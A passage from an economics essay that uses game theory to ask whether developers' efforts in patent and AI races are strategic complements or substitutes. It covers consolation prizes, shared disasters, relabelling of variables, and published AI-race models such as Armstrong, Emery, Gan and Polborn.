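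The two speeds can be complements in proportional terms even where the raw cross-partial is negative, because the cross-partial measures absolute gains. At s₁ = 0.1 and s₂ = 0.5, the cross-partial is about −1.4. When Developer 1 moves from 0.1 to 0.2, it gains 0.095 against a rival at 0.3 but only 0.079 against a rival at 0.5. As a share of its payoff at 0.1, however, the gain rises from 42% to 52%. A speed of 0.1 is also far below what Developer 1 would choose against a rival at 0.5, since its best response is 0.366.

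The result depends on whether a developer bears the loss only if it wins or in either case, and both assumptions are plausible. Suppose that Developer 1 suffers an expected loss of s₁² from its own unsafe work whether it wins or loses, perhaps because accidents happen during development. Its payoff is then s₁/(s₁ + s₂) − s₁². This is the up-front race in the table, where the best response peaks at 0.354 and then falls as the rival speeds up. Against a fast rival, this developer becomes more careful, while one that bears the loss only after winning becomes less careful.

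### What the loser receives

So far the loser has received nothing. In practice it may imitate the winner, buy a licence or keep part of the market. Suppose that a developer receives a fixed payoff L when a rival wins, with L below V. In the pay-as-you-go race, its value is now

U = (hV + aL − c(h))/(h + a + r).

The best rate still satisfies c′(h) = V − U. The derivative of U with respect to the rivals' rate is (L − U)/(h + a + r), because a small change in h from its best value has no first-order effect on U. So if being in the race is worth more to the developer than losing (U > L), a faster rival lowers U and the developer speeds up, while if it is worth less (U < L), a faster rival raises U and the developer slows down.

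Doraszelski proves this for two identical firms and calls the two cases a preemption game and a waiting game. If the loser gets nothing, the race is always a preemption game. If imitation is free and immediate, so that L = V, it is always a waiting game. Reinganum points out for a similar model that even then firms do not simply wait, because the rival may never succeed.

The value U itself depends on the rival's rate, which might suggest that the sign could switch as the rival speeds up. It cannot. Subtracting L from U gives

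U − L = [h(V − L) − c(h) − rL]/(h + a + r).

The rival's rate appears only in the denominator, so it does not affect whether U exceeds L. U exceeds L when the largest possible value of h(V − L) − c(h) is greater than rL. The developer thus compares the best net gain per unit of time from its own research with the interest it forgoes while it waits for the loser's payoff.

Without interest, a developer always speeds up in response to a faster rival, whatever the consolation prize L, as long as winning is worth more than losing and slow research costs little. With a prize of 1, a cost of h² for research at rate h, and an interest rate of 0.05, the developer speeds up if L is below about 0.64 and slows down if it is above. Against a rival that does almost nothing, the best rate is 0.179 whatever L is. Against an extremely fast rival, it approaches (1 − L)/2. As the rival gets faster, the best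 response moves from 0.179 up towards 0.35 if L is 0.3, or down towards 0.15 if L is 0.7. Doraszelski cites a 1989 test by Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph that compares these two endpoints, under the names "profit incentive" and "competitive threat".

When U exceeds L, the logarithm of U − L has increasing differences, so the game is supermodular on that scale with any number of developers. When U is below L, the efforts are substitutes at every rate, and no change of scale removes this. Reversing the order of one developer's efforts still makes the game supermodular, but only with two developers.

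A consolation prize does less in the up-front race. There, best responses rise only where

h − a > r(V + L)/(V − L),

so without interest L has no effect on the sign, and with interest a larger L only widens the lead a developer needs before it responds to rivals by speeding up.

Competing firms do more research than is jointly optimal exactly when U is greater than L, which is also exactly when their efforts are complements. Doraszelski compares two competing firms with the same two firms acting jointly. When the winner gets 0.23 and the loser gets nothing, each firm's effort is about 0.17 if they compete and 0.085 if they cooperate. When the loser also gets 0.23, each firm's effort is 0.073 if they compete and 0.129 if they cooperate. In this example, competing firms go from too much research to too little when the loser gets about 0.12, a little over half the prize.

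Knowing how hard two firms work is not enough to tell whether one would slow down if the other did. Doraszelski shows that many pairs of rewards lead both firms to the same effort of about 0.085. One pair gives the winner 0.112 and the loser nothing, and another gives them 0.23 and 0.188. Best responses have a slope of about +0.12 under the first pair and about −0.19 under the second, so one firm's restraint would slow the other only under the first.

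Two rivals in the same race can also have responses of opposite sign. *Incumbency and R&D Incentives* (Gans and Stern, 2000) studies an established firm and an entrant that can license its invention to the established firm. The entrant always responds to more research by the incumbent with more of its own. The incumbent also does more if the entrant's research hurts it, but does less if that research helps it, as happens when the licence is fairly cheap. In terms of the rule, a cheap licence raises the incumbent's L above its value of staying in the race. Order reversal then fails because one best response rises and the other falls, as in the penalty kick.

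### Disasters that everybody shares

A shared disaster may work in either direction, depending on whether research causes it. Consider first a danger that hangs over everyone until somebody succeeds, such as a disease that the new technology would control. It strikes at a constant rate δ, ends the race and costs each developer D. In the pay-as-you-go race, best responses now rise only if the largest value of h(V − L) − c(h) exceeds

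rL + δ(L + D).

The danger raises this threshold, so efforts are more likely to be substitutes. Every developer wants the race to end soon, and a faster rival gives a developer more reason to leave the work to others. Efforts were complements in the example with L = 0.3, but if a disaster causes a loss twice the size of the prize, they become substitutes once δ exceeds about 0.047.

Now suppose that research itself causes the disaster, which strikes at γ times the developers' combined success rate. A rival's research then brings two things, the loser's payoff and some risk of disaster. The threshold becomes

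r(L − γD)/(1 + γ),

which is lower than without the disaster, so complements become more likely. With L = 0.7, where efforts were substitutes, a disaster that costs twice the prize makes them complements once there is slightly more than one disaster for every ten successes. The rival's speed has made the developer's own position less worth preserving, so it has less to lose by hurrying.

In that model, going slowly does not make any one success safer. It does in the race between speed and safety, so let a failure of the winning system there cost both developers D, and let the loser receive L if the winner's system is safe. The payoff is then, apart from a constant and a change of units, the same as if failure cost nothing extra and the loser received

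M = (L + D)/(1 + D).

A disaster that is worse than losing acts like a consolation prize, because it makes a rival's safe victory relatively more attractive. The equilibrium speed is (1 − M)/(3 − M). If the loser gets nothing and the loss from a disaster equals the value of the prize, M is 1/2 and the speed is 1/5, down from 1/3 when M is 0.

The efforts remain complements for every M below 1, and the slope of the best response at equilibrium is (1 + M)/4. It rises from 0.25 when M is 0, meaning disaster brings no extra loss, to 0.375 when M is ½. A worse disaster therefore makes both developers slower and makes each respond more strongly to the other's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar tendency to match in their model of two firms that can pace development, where racing and pacing are both equilibria at intermediate levels of risk.

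Some shared disasters do not change the sign. In Gan's model, for example, a rival's speed lowers a lab's chance of survival by the same factor whatever speed the lab chooses.

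## Which changes of variable relabel a race, and which make it a different game?

The survival factor in Gan's model can make a lab much worse off without changing its best speed. Many differences between race models also leave the best speed unchanged, but others that look just as minor turn complements into substitutes.

### Changes that leave best responses alone

Suppose we replace Developer 1's payoff u(x, y) with φ(u, y), where φ is strictly increasing in u. The change can depend on the rival's effort y. For example, φ could triple the payoff against a slow rival and double it against a fast one, or add a bonus that depends on y. For any given y, the old and new payoffs rank Developer 1's efforts in the same order, so the best response stays the same.

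For smooth payoffs, the derivative of the new payoff with respect to x is φᵤ·(∂u/∂x), where φᵤ is the positive rate at which φ rises with u. Differentiating this with respect to y gives the new cross-partial,

φᵤ·∂²u/∂x∂y + (dφᵤ/dy)·∂u/∂x,

where dφᵤ/dy includes the effect of y on φᵤ through u. At an interior best response ∂u/∂x is zero, so only the first term remains. In the same way, the second own-derivative there becomes φᵤ·∂²u/∂x². The slope of the best response is minus the ratio of these two, so φᵤ cancels and the slope does not change at all. At any other effort the second term remains and can reverse the sign.

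In the shared market, Developer 1 earns x(30 − x − y), and its maximum payoff against a given y is (30 − y)²/4. Suppose we measure its payoff as a percentage of that maximum. If Developer 1 raises its effort from 2 to 3, its original payoff rises by 15 against a rival at 10 and by 11 against a rival at 14. As a percentage of the maximum, the gain is 15 points against a rival at 10 and about 17 against a rival at 14. The cross-partial is −1 everywhere on the original scale, but on the new scale it is positive at every effort below (30 − y)/4. The best response is still (30 − y)/2, with slope −1/2.

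We can also relabel the actions, replacing x with X = f(x) and y with Y = g(y). This multiplies the slope of Developer 1's best response by f′(x)/g′(y). The slope keeps its sign if f and g are both increasing or both decreasing, and changes sign if only one of them is decreasing, which is order reversal. Milgrom and Roberts put prices on a log scale for constant-elasticity demand, which makes it easier to show that the pricing game has only one equilibrium.

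The size of a slope therefore depends on the units, but the product of the two developers' slopes at an equilibrium does not. Developer 2's slope is multiplied by g′(y)/f′(x), which cancels the factor on developer 1's slope. The product is 1/9 in the arms race and 1/4 in the shared market, whatever units or directions we choose. A positive product means the two best responses slope in the same direction, so either both developers see complements or both see substitutes. If the product is negative, no relabelling of this kind can make the game supermodular. *Ordinal potentials in smooth games* shows that such a game cannot have an ordinal potential either. An ordinal potential is a single function of all the actions that rises exactly when a player's own switch raises that player's payoff.

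Rescaling payoffs can change which equilibrium a developer prefers. The proof that every developer does best in the slowest equilibrium compares payoffs at different levels of rival effort, and a rescaling that depends on y can reverse those comparisons.

### Contests with different rules and the same best responses

Chowdhury and Sheremeta call two contests strategically equivalent if they have the same best responses. They study two-player lottery contests in which the winner and the loser may each pay for some of their own effort and some of the other's. In one pair of contests, two litigants fight over a prize of 100. Under the first rule each pays its own costs, and under the second the winner pays everyone's. The expected payoff under the second rule is

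(100 − x − y)·x/(x + y) = 100x/(x + y) − x,

which is exactly the payoff under the first. Both litigants spend 25 in either case.

Other equivalent contests have the same best responses but different payoffs. If each of two researchers also gains 0.4 for every unit of the other's effort, whoever wins, they still choose 25 each but earn 35 instead of 25. Similarly, players choose efforts of 31.25 whether the prize grows by 0.2 per unit of total effort or stays fixed while each player receives 0.2 per unit of total effort. They earn 25 in the first case and 31.25 in the second. Chowdhury and Sheremeta suggest that a government could choose the equivalent contest that gives players a higher payoff for the same effort.

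In a contest where only the winner pays for its effort, the payoff is a product and its logarithm has increasing differences. Now suppose that the loser must pay for both players' efforts. The expected payoff becomes

(100 − x)·x/(x + y) − y.

The new term, −y, does not depend on the player's own effort, so best responses still rise everywhere and both players still choose 33.3. But their equilibrium payoff falls from 33.3 to zero, and the payoff is negative at some efforts, so we cannot take its logarithm there. The log test can therefore fail for a payoff whose best responses never fall. Adding y back makes the test work without changing behaviour, so it is worth removing any terms that depend only on the rival's action before taking logarithms.

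These equivalences require players to care only about their average payoff. A contest in which the loser pays for everything is riskier than one in which the loser pays nothing. Chowdhury and Sheremeta note that people in laboratory contests are usually risk-averse and make mistakes.

How effort and luck combine can also be a matter of labelling. Giebe and Gürtler (2026), in *When is a contest “additive”?*, study contests in which each player's performance depends on effort and luck, and the best performance wins. Many models add the two. If performance is effort times luck instead, its logarithm is the sum of log effort and log luck. Taking logarithms does not change who performs best, so the contest is additive once effort, luck and the cost of effort are expressed in new units. Each player's payoff is unchanged at every combination of efforts, even if the players differ in ability or dislike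 risk. Giebe and Gürtler prove that a contest can be rewritten as additive if and only if the rate at which effort substitutes for luck is a function of effort times a function of luck. Many standard forms meet this condition, so Giebe and Gürtler call additivity a normalisation within this class.

Luck in research seems to be heavy-tailed. When such luck is added to effort, the win probability is not log-supermodular everywhere. But if luck multiplies effort and follows a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, the win probability is log-supermodular. This is because the logarithm of Pareto luck has an exponential distribution, and the difference between two exponential draws has a log-concave distribution. So knowing that the value of inventions has a heavy tail is not enough to determine whether the win probability is log-supermodular. We also need to know whether luck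 adds to effort or multiplies it.

Changing the units of a race leaves the game the same only if the distribution of luck changes with them. Giebe and Gürtler show that if the distribution stays the same, two otherwise equivalent technologies can have different optimal prizes. If luck is exponential and adds to effort, it makes no difference how an organiser divides the prize money, as long as the last player gets nothing. If the same luck multiplies effort, giving everything to the winner is best.

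### What the rival holds fixed

Two firms sell similar but not identical products and have no costs. If Firm 1 sells x and Firm 2 sells y, Firm 1's price is 30 − x − ½y and Firm 2's is 30 − y − ½x. If the firms choose outputs, Firm 1 maximises x(30 − x − ½y). Its best response is 15 − y/4, which falls as y rises, so outputs are strategic substitutes.

We can also solve the two price equations for the outputs. With prices p₁ and p₂, Firm 1 sells

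x = 20 − (4/3)p₁ + (2/3)p₂.

If the firms choose prices, Firm 1 maximises p₁ times this quantity. Its best response is 7.5 + p₂/4, so prices are complements. Both models have the same customers and products, and the same profit at any given pair of outputs.

The games differ in what each firm expects the other to hold fixed. To sell another unit, Firm 1 must cut its price by 1 if Firm 2's output is fixed, but only by 0.75 if Firm 2's price is fixed, because Firm 2 then loses half a unit of sales to Firm 1. Expanding is more profitable in the second case, so the firms end up producing more. The table includes the mixed case, in which Firm 1 chooses its output and Firm 2 its price.

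| Firm 1 sets | Firm 2 sets | Slope of Firm 1's best response | Slope of Firm 2's best response | Outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| output | output | −1/4 | −1/4 | 12 and 12 | 144 and 144 |
| price | price | +1/4 | +1/4 | 13.3 and 13.3 | 133.3 and 133.3 |
| output | price | +1/3 | −1/4 | 13.8 and 11.5 | 143.8 and 133.1 |

A relabelling cannot move an equilibrium, so these are three different games. Reversing one firm's order cannot make the third supermodular, because the two slopes have opposite signs. Barthel and Hoffmann (2019), in *Characterizing monotone games*, find the same pattern in markets with any number of firms of each type, as long as the products are substitutes.

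When Firm 2's action is fixed, Firm 1 can name either a price or an output, because either one picks a point on the same demand line. The choice matters to Firm 2, which takes Firm 1's price as given in one case and Firm 1's output in the other. Firm 1's price depends on both firms' outputs. A change of variable only relabels the game if we can compute each player's new action from that player's old action alone. Otherwise it may change the game.

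Which variable a firm holds fixed is a fact about the firm, and sometimes the firm can choose it. *Price and Quantity Competition in a Differentiated Duopoly* (Singh and Vives, 1984) shows that if the products are substitutes, a firm that can commit to either a price or a quantity does better with a quantity, whatever its rival does. This holds in the table, where Firm 2 earns 144 with an output and 133.1 with a price when Firm 1 sets an output. Vives and Vravosinos report a related result by Jun and Vives for duopolies that last indefinitely. If firms pay to adjust their output, a firm that expands today leads its rival to produce less tomorrow, while if they pay to adjust their prices, a higher price today leads to a higher rival price tomorrow.

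### Speed, safety and lead

The same question arises in a race between developers. The arms-race payoff 20(x − y) − ½(x − y)² − x² can describe this race, with x as a developer's own speed and y as its rival's. If each developer treats the other's speed as fixed, speeds are complements and both choose a speed of 10.

Suppose that developers also learn from each other, so that each one's speed is the corners it cuts on safety plus half of the other's speed:

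x = e + ½y and y = f + ½x,

where e and f are the corners that Developers 1 and 2 cut. If Developer 2 has a fixed safety standard, f does not change when Developer 1 speeds up, but y does. Each unit of extra speed then adds only half a unit to Developer 1's lead. Developer 1's best speed is (20 + f)/4.5, and the corner-cutting needed to reach it is

e = (10 − f)/3.

If Developer 2 chooses a lower safety level, Developer 1 now chooses a higher one. Safety levels are therefore substitutes, although the payoffs are the same as in the game where speeds were complements. Both developers reach a speed of 5 instead of 10.

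A developer with a set launch date fixes its speed and uses what it learns from others to take more care, while one with a set testing standard fixes its safety and uses what it learns to move faster. A modeller has to decide which description fits, unless developers learn nothing from each other. In that case the decision does not matter, because each developer's speed depends only on its own safety level, and choosing safety is the same as choosing speed in reverse.

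A developer could also try to hold its lead fixed by adjusting to its rival's speed. If Developer 2 always stays d units ahead, Developer 1's payoff is −20d − ½d² − x². Extra speed lowers Developer 1's payoff without closing the gap, so its best speed is zero for every d. Developer 2 then does best with a lead of 6.7. Only one developer can do this, since they cannot both be ahead, and it requires Developer 2 to see its rival's speed and respond before the race ends.

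Describing Developer 2's choice as a lead instead of a speed also makes the same response look different. When Developer 1 speeds up by one unit, Developer 2's best speed rises by a third of a unit, so its best lead shrinks by two thirds of a unit.

### Stocks of arms and yearly investments

In the arms race that Milgrom and Roberts extend over many periods, a country's stock of arms is what remains of last period's stock plus what it has just built. If xₜ is the stock in period t and δ is the share that wears out in each period, investment is

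Iₜ = xₜ − (1 − δ)xₜ₋₁.

In each period, a country with arms stock xₜ gains B(xₜ − yₜ) from its lead over a rival with stock yₜ and pays C(Iₜ) to invest Iₜ, where B is concave and C is convex. Each country chooses its whole path of arms at the start. Milgrom and Roberts show that the game is supermodular when we describe a path by the stock in each period, but not when we describe it by the investment.

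Each country can convert its own path between the two descriptions without knowing the rival's, so the change is harmless by the test above, and the best responses are the same paths. But the change does affect which paths count as higher than others. A country that builds 20 units in the first year and 5 in the second has more stock in both years than one that builds 10 and then 10, but it invests less in the second year.

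More arms on the rival's side, in any period, raise the value of a country's own investment in every period in which both still exist. But the country's own investments at different dates are substitutes, because a unit built this year is still there next year, when it adds to the lead and so lowers the value of building another. The game in investments is therefore not supermodular, since a supermodular game requires each player's own choices to be complements. Stocks satisfy this requirement, because a larger stock this year makes any given stock next year cheaper to reach. The cross-partial of the cost term, −C(xₜ − (1 − δ)xₜ₋₁), with respect to the two stocks is (1 − δ)C″, which is at least zero.

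A two-year example shows the difference. Each year, each developer gains 20 times its lead minus half the square of its lead, and investing x costs x². Investments do not depreciate. In equilibrium, both developers invest 20 in the first year and 10 in the second. Suppose Developer 1 then receives a subsidy of 10 for each unit it invests in the first year.

| | Developer 1, year 1 | Developer 1, year 2 | Developer 2, year 1 | Developer 2, year 2 |
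|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment before | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Investment after | 23.5 | 9.5 | 21.5 | 10.5 |
| Stock before | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Stock after | 23.5 | 33 | 21.5 | 32 |

All four stocks rise, as the theory guarantees, but Developer 1 invests less in the second year while Developer 2 invests more. Someone who compared only the second-year budgets could easily conclude that efforts were substitutes.

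For AI developers, capability is closer to a stock, since research results and trained staff carry over from one year to the next, while yearly spending on computing power is a flow. A developer that cuts its computing budget after a year of heavy spending may still be racing as hard as before. Capability levels are therefore the better variable for a supermodular model, and yearly spending is a poor guide to whether a developer is responding to its rival.

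Measuring strategies as stocks does not always make the theory apply, because the theory also requires that if two paths are feasible, so is the path that takes the larger of the two stocks in every year. A limit on each year's investment meets this requirement, but a limit on total investment may not. Suppose that half the stock wears out each year and a developer can invest 30 in total. It can reach stocks of 20 and 20 by investing 20 and then 10, or stocks of 0 and 30 by investing everything in the second year. Taking the larger stock in each year gives 20 and 30, which would need a total investment of 40. A developer that has already raised all the money it will get therefore still faces a trade-off between early and late capability, even when its strategy is measured in stocks.

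The result also assumes that developers commit to their paths at the start. If they can watch each other and adjust, each strategy becomes a plan for every situation that might arise. Vives and Vravosinos note that the usual conditions for complementarity are very restrictive in such games, although the wider class of games in which best responses rise with rivals' strategies is much richer.

### Any order at all

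So far we have changed the direction or the units of a developer's efforts. A modeller could go further and rank the players' joint choices in any way that makes best responses rise. Echenique (2001), in *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, finds that nearly all the games economists use have such a ranking, and treats this as a negative result.

Any game with two or more equilibria has a ranking of joint choices under which best responses never fall. The ranking puts one equilibrium below every other joint choice and a second equilibrium above every other joint choice, and it leaves the rest unranked against one another. Whenever one joint choice is ranked below another, either the lower one is the bottom equilibrium or the higher one is the top equilibrium. An equilibrium is its own best response, so in the first case the best response to the lower choice is at the bottom,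 and in the second the best response to the higher choice is at the top. Either way, moving from the lower choice to the higher one cannot lower the best response.

This ranking doesn't measure speed. In the earlier duopoly with equilibria at (5, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 5), we could put (5, 0) at the bottom and (2, 2) at the top. The theory then guarantees that sensible play ends up between the smallest and largest equilibria, but this rules nothing out because every pair of efforts lies between them.

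In some games no ranking does better. Suppose two developers each choose standard A or B and both want to match. If they choose (A, B), each one's best response is to switch, which leads to (B, A), and from there both switch back. If (A, B) ranked below (B, A), best responses could rise with the ranking only if (B, A) also ranked below (A, B), which is impossible. So neither mismatch can rank above the other, and the two equilibria, (A, A) and (B, B), must be at the top and bottom.

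For a game with one equilibrium, Echenique shows that such a ranking exists if and only if best responses do not cycle. This means that if the players start anywhere else and repeatedly all respond to one another's last choices, they never return to where they started. When there are finitely many choices, they must then eventually reach the equilibrium. We can rank a joint choice higher if it needs fewer rounds to get there, and break ties by comparing where the choices lead. Each response takes every joint choice one round closer, so it preserves the ranking. Conversely, suppose a ranking covers every pair of joint choices and best responses rise. If the first response moves the players up, every later response moves them up or leaves them in place, so they never come back. The same holds if the first response moves them down.

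The "if and only if" result is exact when every player always has a single best response. With infinitely many possible efforts, Echenique's ranking may be unrelated to which efforts are close together, so best responses can rise even though the players never settle at the equilibrium. The argument that rising responses cannot cycle can also fail when the ranking leaves some joint choices unranked, unless the game meets further conditions.

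In the penalty kick, the players' responses cycle through all four combinations of left and right. No ranking of the actions can make these responses rise. If one did, players who started at the bottom of the ranking could only move up until they reached an equilibrium, but the game has none unless the players randomise. Echenique shows that, apart from special cases with ties, a two-player game with two actions each either has no equilibrium without randomisation or has a ranking with complementarities. A later version by Echenique shows that nearly all two-player games with an ordinal potential and a finite number of actions also have such a ranking.

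A game can have complementarities under some ranking of joint choices even when the players respond to each other in opposite directions. In the lottery contest with unit costs of 0.5 and 1.5, suppose the leader's effort must lie between 30 and 50 and the laggard's between 7.5 and 20. The leader speeds up when the laggard does, while the laggard eases off when the leader speeds up. Their responses still converge to the equilibrium from any starting point, so by Echenique's theorem such a ranking exists. But we can't use that ranking to predict whether the laggard will speed up.

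Barthel and Hoffmann consider new orders that still rank all of a player's own actions from lowest to highest. They assume that a player's gain from raising its action strictly rises, or strictly falls, with each rival's action. They show that only the original order and its reversal, chosen separately for each player, can then give each player's payoff increasing differences with all its rivals' actions, or decreasing differences with all of them. Neither reversal helps in the lottery example, so no order of this kind makes that game supermodular. Barthel and Hoffmann also observe that Echenique's ranking requires the modeller to know the equilibria already, and need not match any intuitive idea of what counts as more.

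Echenique concludes that complementarity alone has very weak predictive power and becomes useful only with further structure. Echenique's theorem implies that more Cournot models can be given complementarities than Amir identified, but Amir does not need to know any equilibrium in advance. The additional structure in Amir's models, such as log-concave demand and costs that do not fall with output, also leads to substantive results about prices and entry.

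Predictions about how an equilibrium moves place some limits on the choice of ranking. Echenique asks whether a modeller could choose the ranking so that any observed shift in equilibrium, say after a subsidy, counts as an increase that the theory explains. This is not always possible. Let s be the equilibrium before the subsidy and t the equilibrium after it, and suppose that the best response to some other joint choice was t before the subsidy and is s after it. To explain the shift, the ranking must put t above s, and the subsidy must raise best responses everywhere. But the subsidy moves the best response to that other choice from t down to s, so no ranking meets both conditions.

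## In which AI race models is the substitutability an artifact?

In most models of AI races, unlike models of patent races, a faster developer makes a disaster more likely. Whether this makes the developers' speeds complements depends largely on whose speed affects the probability of disaster. In some models it is only the winner's, and in others it is the fastest developer's or everybody's. Gan calculates how one lab's best speed responds to another's, but for most of the other models we have to work out the sign of this response from the stated payoff.

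### Only the winner's safety counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that several later papers start from. Each of n developers has a capability c, drawn uniformly between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e is the "enmity" between developers. A disaster is worth 0 to all.

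If nobody knows any capability, including its own, each developer chooses safety s = µ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. For example, two developers with e = 1 and µ = 1 each choose ½. Armstrong and colleagues show that more enmity raises the risk of disaster, and that adding developers usually does too. If developers know all the capabilities, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, so a close race is the most dangerous.

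These results describe equilibria. To see how one developer responds to another, let G(t) be a developer's chance of winning when its safety is t below its rival's. With two developers, Developer 1's payoff is

(1 − e)s₂ + [s₁ − (1 − e)s₂]·G(s₂ − s₁).

The first term depends only on the rival, so we can drop it without changing any best response. The logarithm of what remains has the cross-partial

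(1 − e)/[s₁ − (1 − e)s₂]² − (log G)″(s₂ − s₁).

The gap between two uniformly distributed capabilities has a log-concave distribution, so the log payoff has a positive cross-partial wherever it is defined, which is where s₁ exceeds (1 − e)s₂. Below that level, a developer would rather lose than win and does at least as well by choosing full safety. A developer's best response therefore never falls as its rival's safety rises, so safety levels are complements. Speeds are complements too, because speed is safety measured in reverse for both developers.

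The apparent substitutability in the raw payoff is an artifact of scale. With e = 1 and µ = 1, raising safety from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers Developer 1's payoff by about 0.024 if its rival's safety is 0.2 and by 0.032 if it is 0.4, so extra safety looks less attractive against the more careful rival. But the loss is 37% of the payoff in the first case and 22% in the second. Both 0.8 and 0.9 are also far above Developer 1's best responses, which are 0.4 in the first case and 0.47 in the second. As in the earlier race between speed and safety, cutting corners hurts a developer only if it wins.

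Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, keep this payoff but let luck affect who wins. The chance of winning is a logistic function of the difference in scores, and a parameter m measures how decisive a lead is. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the limit of infinite m. Emery and colleagues find that letting developers see each other's capabilities, instead of only their own, raises the risk only when leads are decisive enough. In their simulation with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the threshold is an m of about 6. Below that, developers that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger from those that learn they are close.

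Logistic luck is also log-concave, so safety levels remain complements. If P is Developer 1's chance of winning, its best safety level satisfies

s₁ = (1 − e)s₂ + 1/[m(1 − P)].

Differentiating this gives a slope of 1 − e(1 − P), where e is enmity and 1 − P is the chance of losing. With full enmity (e = 1), the slope is P, the developer's own chance of winning.

With m = 5, full enmity and known capabilities, two equally capable developers each choose a safety level of 0.4. If a rule raises Developer 2's level to 0.6, Developer 1 raises its own to 0.51. If Developer 1 is instead 0.2 ahead in capability, it chooses 0.48 and Developer 2 chooses 0.34. The slopes of their best responses are then 0.58 and 0.42, so each developer raises its safety level when the other does. In a two-player contest with a fixed prize and effort that is sunk whether they win or lose, the leader and the laggard could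 not both respond in the same direction. When capabilities are equal, a more decisive race lowers both developers' safety levels without changing the slope.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies a logistic win probability to two countries that choose between a moratorium, with a safety level of 1, and a race, with a safety level of 0.85. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W. Suppose the countries are equally capable, W is 1 and, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety counts. Let p be a country's chance of winning if it races alone. A country that expects the other to choose a moratorium does the same if p is below 58.8%, and a country that expects the other to race also races if p is above 57.5%. Between those figures, a joint moratorium and a joint race are both equilibria. This range is narrow, so the complementarity determines the outcome only when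 p falls within it.

### Everyone's safety counts

Emery and colleagues argue that the losers' systems could also do serious harm. In a second version of their model, safety is a weighted sum of the developers' safety levels, with weight γ on the winner's and 1 − γ on the losers'. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the losers' weight grows, partly because each developer can rely on the others' precautions.

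That free riding also weakens the complementarity. With two equally capable developers, the cross-partial at the symmetric equilibrium is

(m/4)(2 − e)(2γ − 1).

The slope is positive if the winner's safety counts for more than the loser's, zero if they count equally, and negative if the loser's counts for more. With full enmity, the slope is ½ when γ = 1 and ⅓ when γ = ¾. Emery and colleagues expect γ to be near 1 if one developer suddenly discovers the decisive algorithm, and the weights to be closer to equal if capabilities grow gradually and the losers are not far behind. How one developer responds to another therefore depends on how the technology develops. If the slope is zero, rescaling cannot make it positive.

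In Gan's model the labs' hazards add up, and only the prize makes one lab's best speed depend on another's. Gan's formula also gives the sign away from the symmetric equilibrium. With Π for the prize, B for the value a lab keeps either way and p for its chance of winning, the lab responds to a faster rival by speeding up if

Πp² > B(1 − 2p)

and by slowing down if the inequality is reversed. When the prize is three times B, as in Gan's baseline, the dividing line is a one-in-three chance.

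This explains why Gan's three equal labs ignore a small act of restraint but respond to a large one. Each starts exactly on the line between substitutes and complements. When one lab drops out of contention, the other two have better odds of winning, which puts them on the side where speeds are complements. In Gan's calibration, if one lab cuts the share of its computing power spent on research from 50% to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule binding all three labs would lower it to 6%.

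With only two labs and the same prize, a laggard whose chance of winning is below a third slows down when the leader speeds up. This substitutability is real, because Gan's log payoff already includes cost, risk and discounting, and a negative cross-derivative at an interior best response stays negative under every rescaling. Order reversal does not help, since the leader speeds up when the laggard does. But the one-third threshold depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is 15 times B, the threshold falls to one in five, and if the prize is everything, speeds are complements for every lab.

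### The fastest developer sets the risk

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that there is an unknown critical level beyond which a technology destroys everyone. Each developer chooses how loosely to restrain its own version. Looser restraint makes the technology stronger in a later contest, and only the loosest restraint matters for the risk. If x and y are the two developers' levels and z is the larger of them, Developer 1's payoff is

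[1 − F(z)]·π·xᵅ/(xᵅ + yᵅ) − F(z),

where F(z) is the probability of catastrophe, π is the value of winning, and α measures how decisive strength is. A catastrophe costs each developer 1.

Polborn's central argument is that a developer below its rival's level can loosen its restraint without adding any risk, because the rival already sets z, so it gains by doing so until it has caught up. Polborn concludes that in every equilibrium without randomisation all developers choose the same level, even if they value winning differently. The developer that values winning most determines which common levels can be equilibria, because it is most tempted to go further.

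A laggard's cross-partial is nevertheless negative. Let α = 1, π = 1 and F(z) = z. Moving from 0.1 to 0.2 gains a developer 0.133 if its rival is at 0.2, but only 0.08 if the rival is at 0.4. Both gains are positive, so the laggard moves in either case and keeps raising its level until it matches its rival. A modeller who only compared the sizes of the gains would wrongly call the levels substitutes.

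A complete argument uses only levels at or above the rival's, because a developer never wants a lower one. At these levels the developer is the leader, and its cross-partial is positive. The range of these levels also moves up as the rival's level rises. The general version of Topkis's theorem allows for this shift and implies that best responses never fall as the rival's level rises. In the example, the best response to y is √((y² + y)/2) − y if y is below 1/7, and y itself above that. Every common level from 1/7 up to the highest feasible one is an equilibrium. If both developers are at 0.3 and a rule limits Developer 2 to 0.1, Developer 1 drops to about 0.13.

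This verdict depends on how the developers' risks combine. Suppose that the probability of catastrophe in the example is x + y instead of the larger of the two. Developer 1's payoff becomes

πx/(x + y) − (1 + π)x − y.

Apart from the last term, which the developer cannot influence, this is the payoff in a lottery contest with a unit cost of 1 + π. Equal developers then don't respond to small changes in each other's levels. If they are unequal, one raises its level when the other does, and the other lowers its level in response to the same change. The larger of the two levels describes the risk better if the danger is a single fact about the technology, as it was when physicists on the Manhattan Project asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The sum describes it better if each laboratory can have its own accident.

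Fudenberg and Koh also let the leader set the risk, but their firms can adjust at every moment. Each firm adds to its capability at a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g below 1, and disaster can strike only while the higher of the two capabilities is above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh chose the profit rate exp(αA − βA′) for simplicity. Another unit of capability then has the same proportional effect at every level, so only the moving threshold makes one date different from another.

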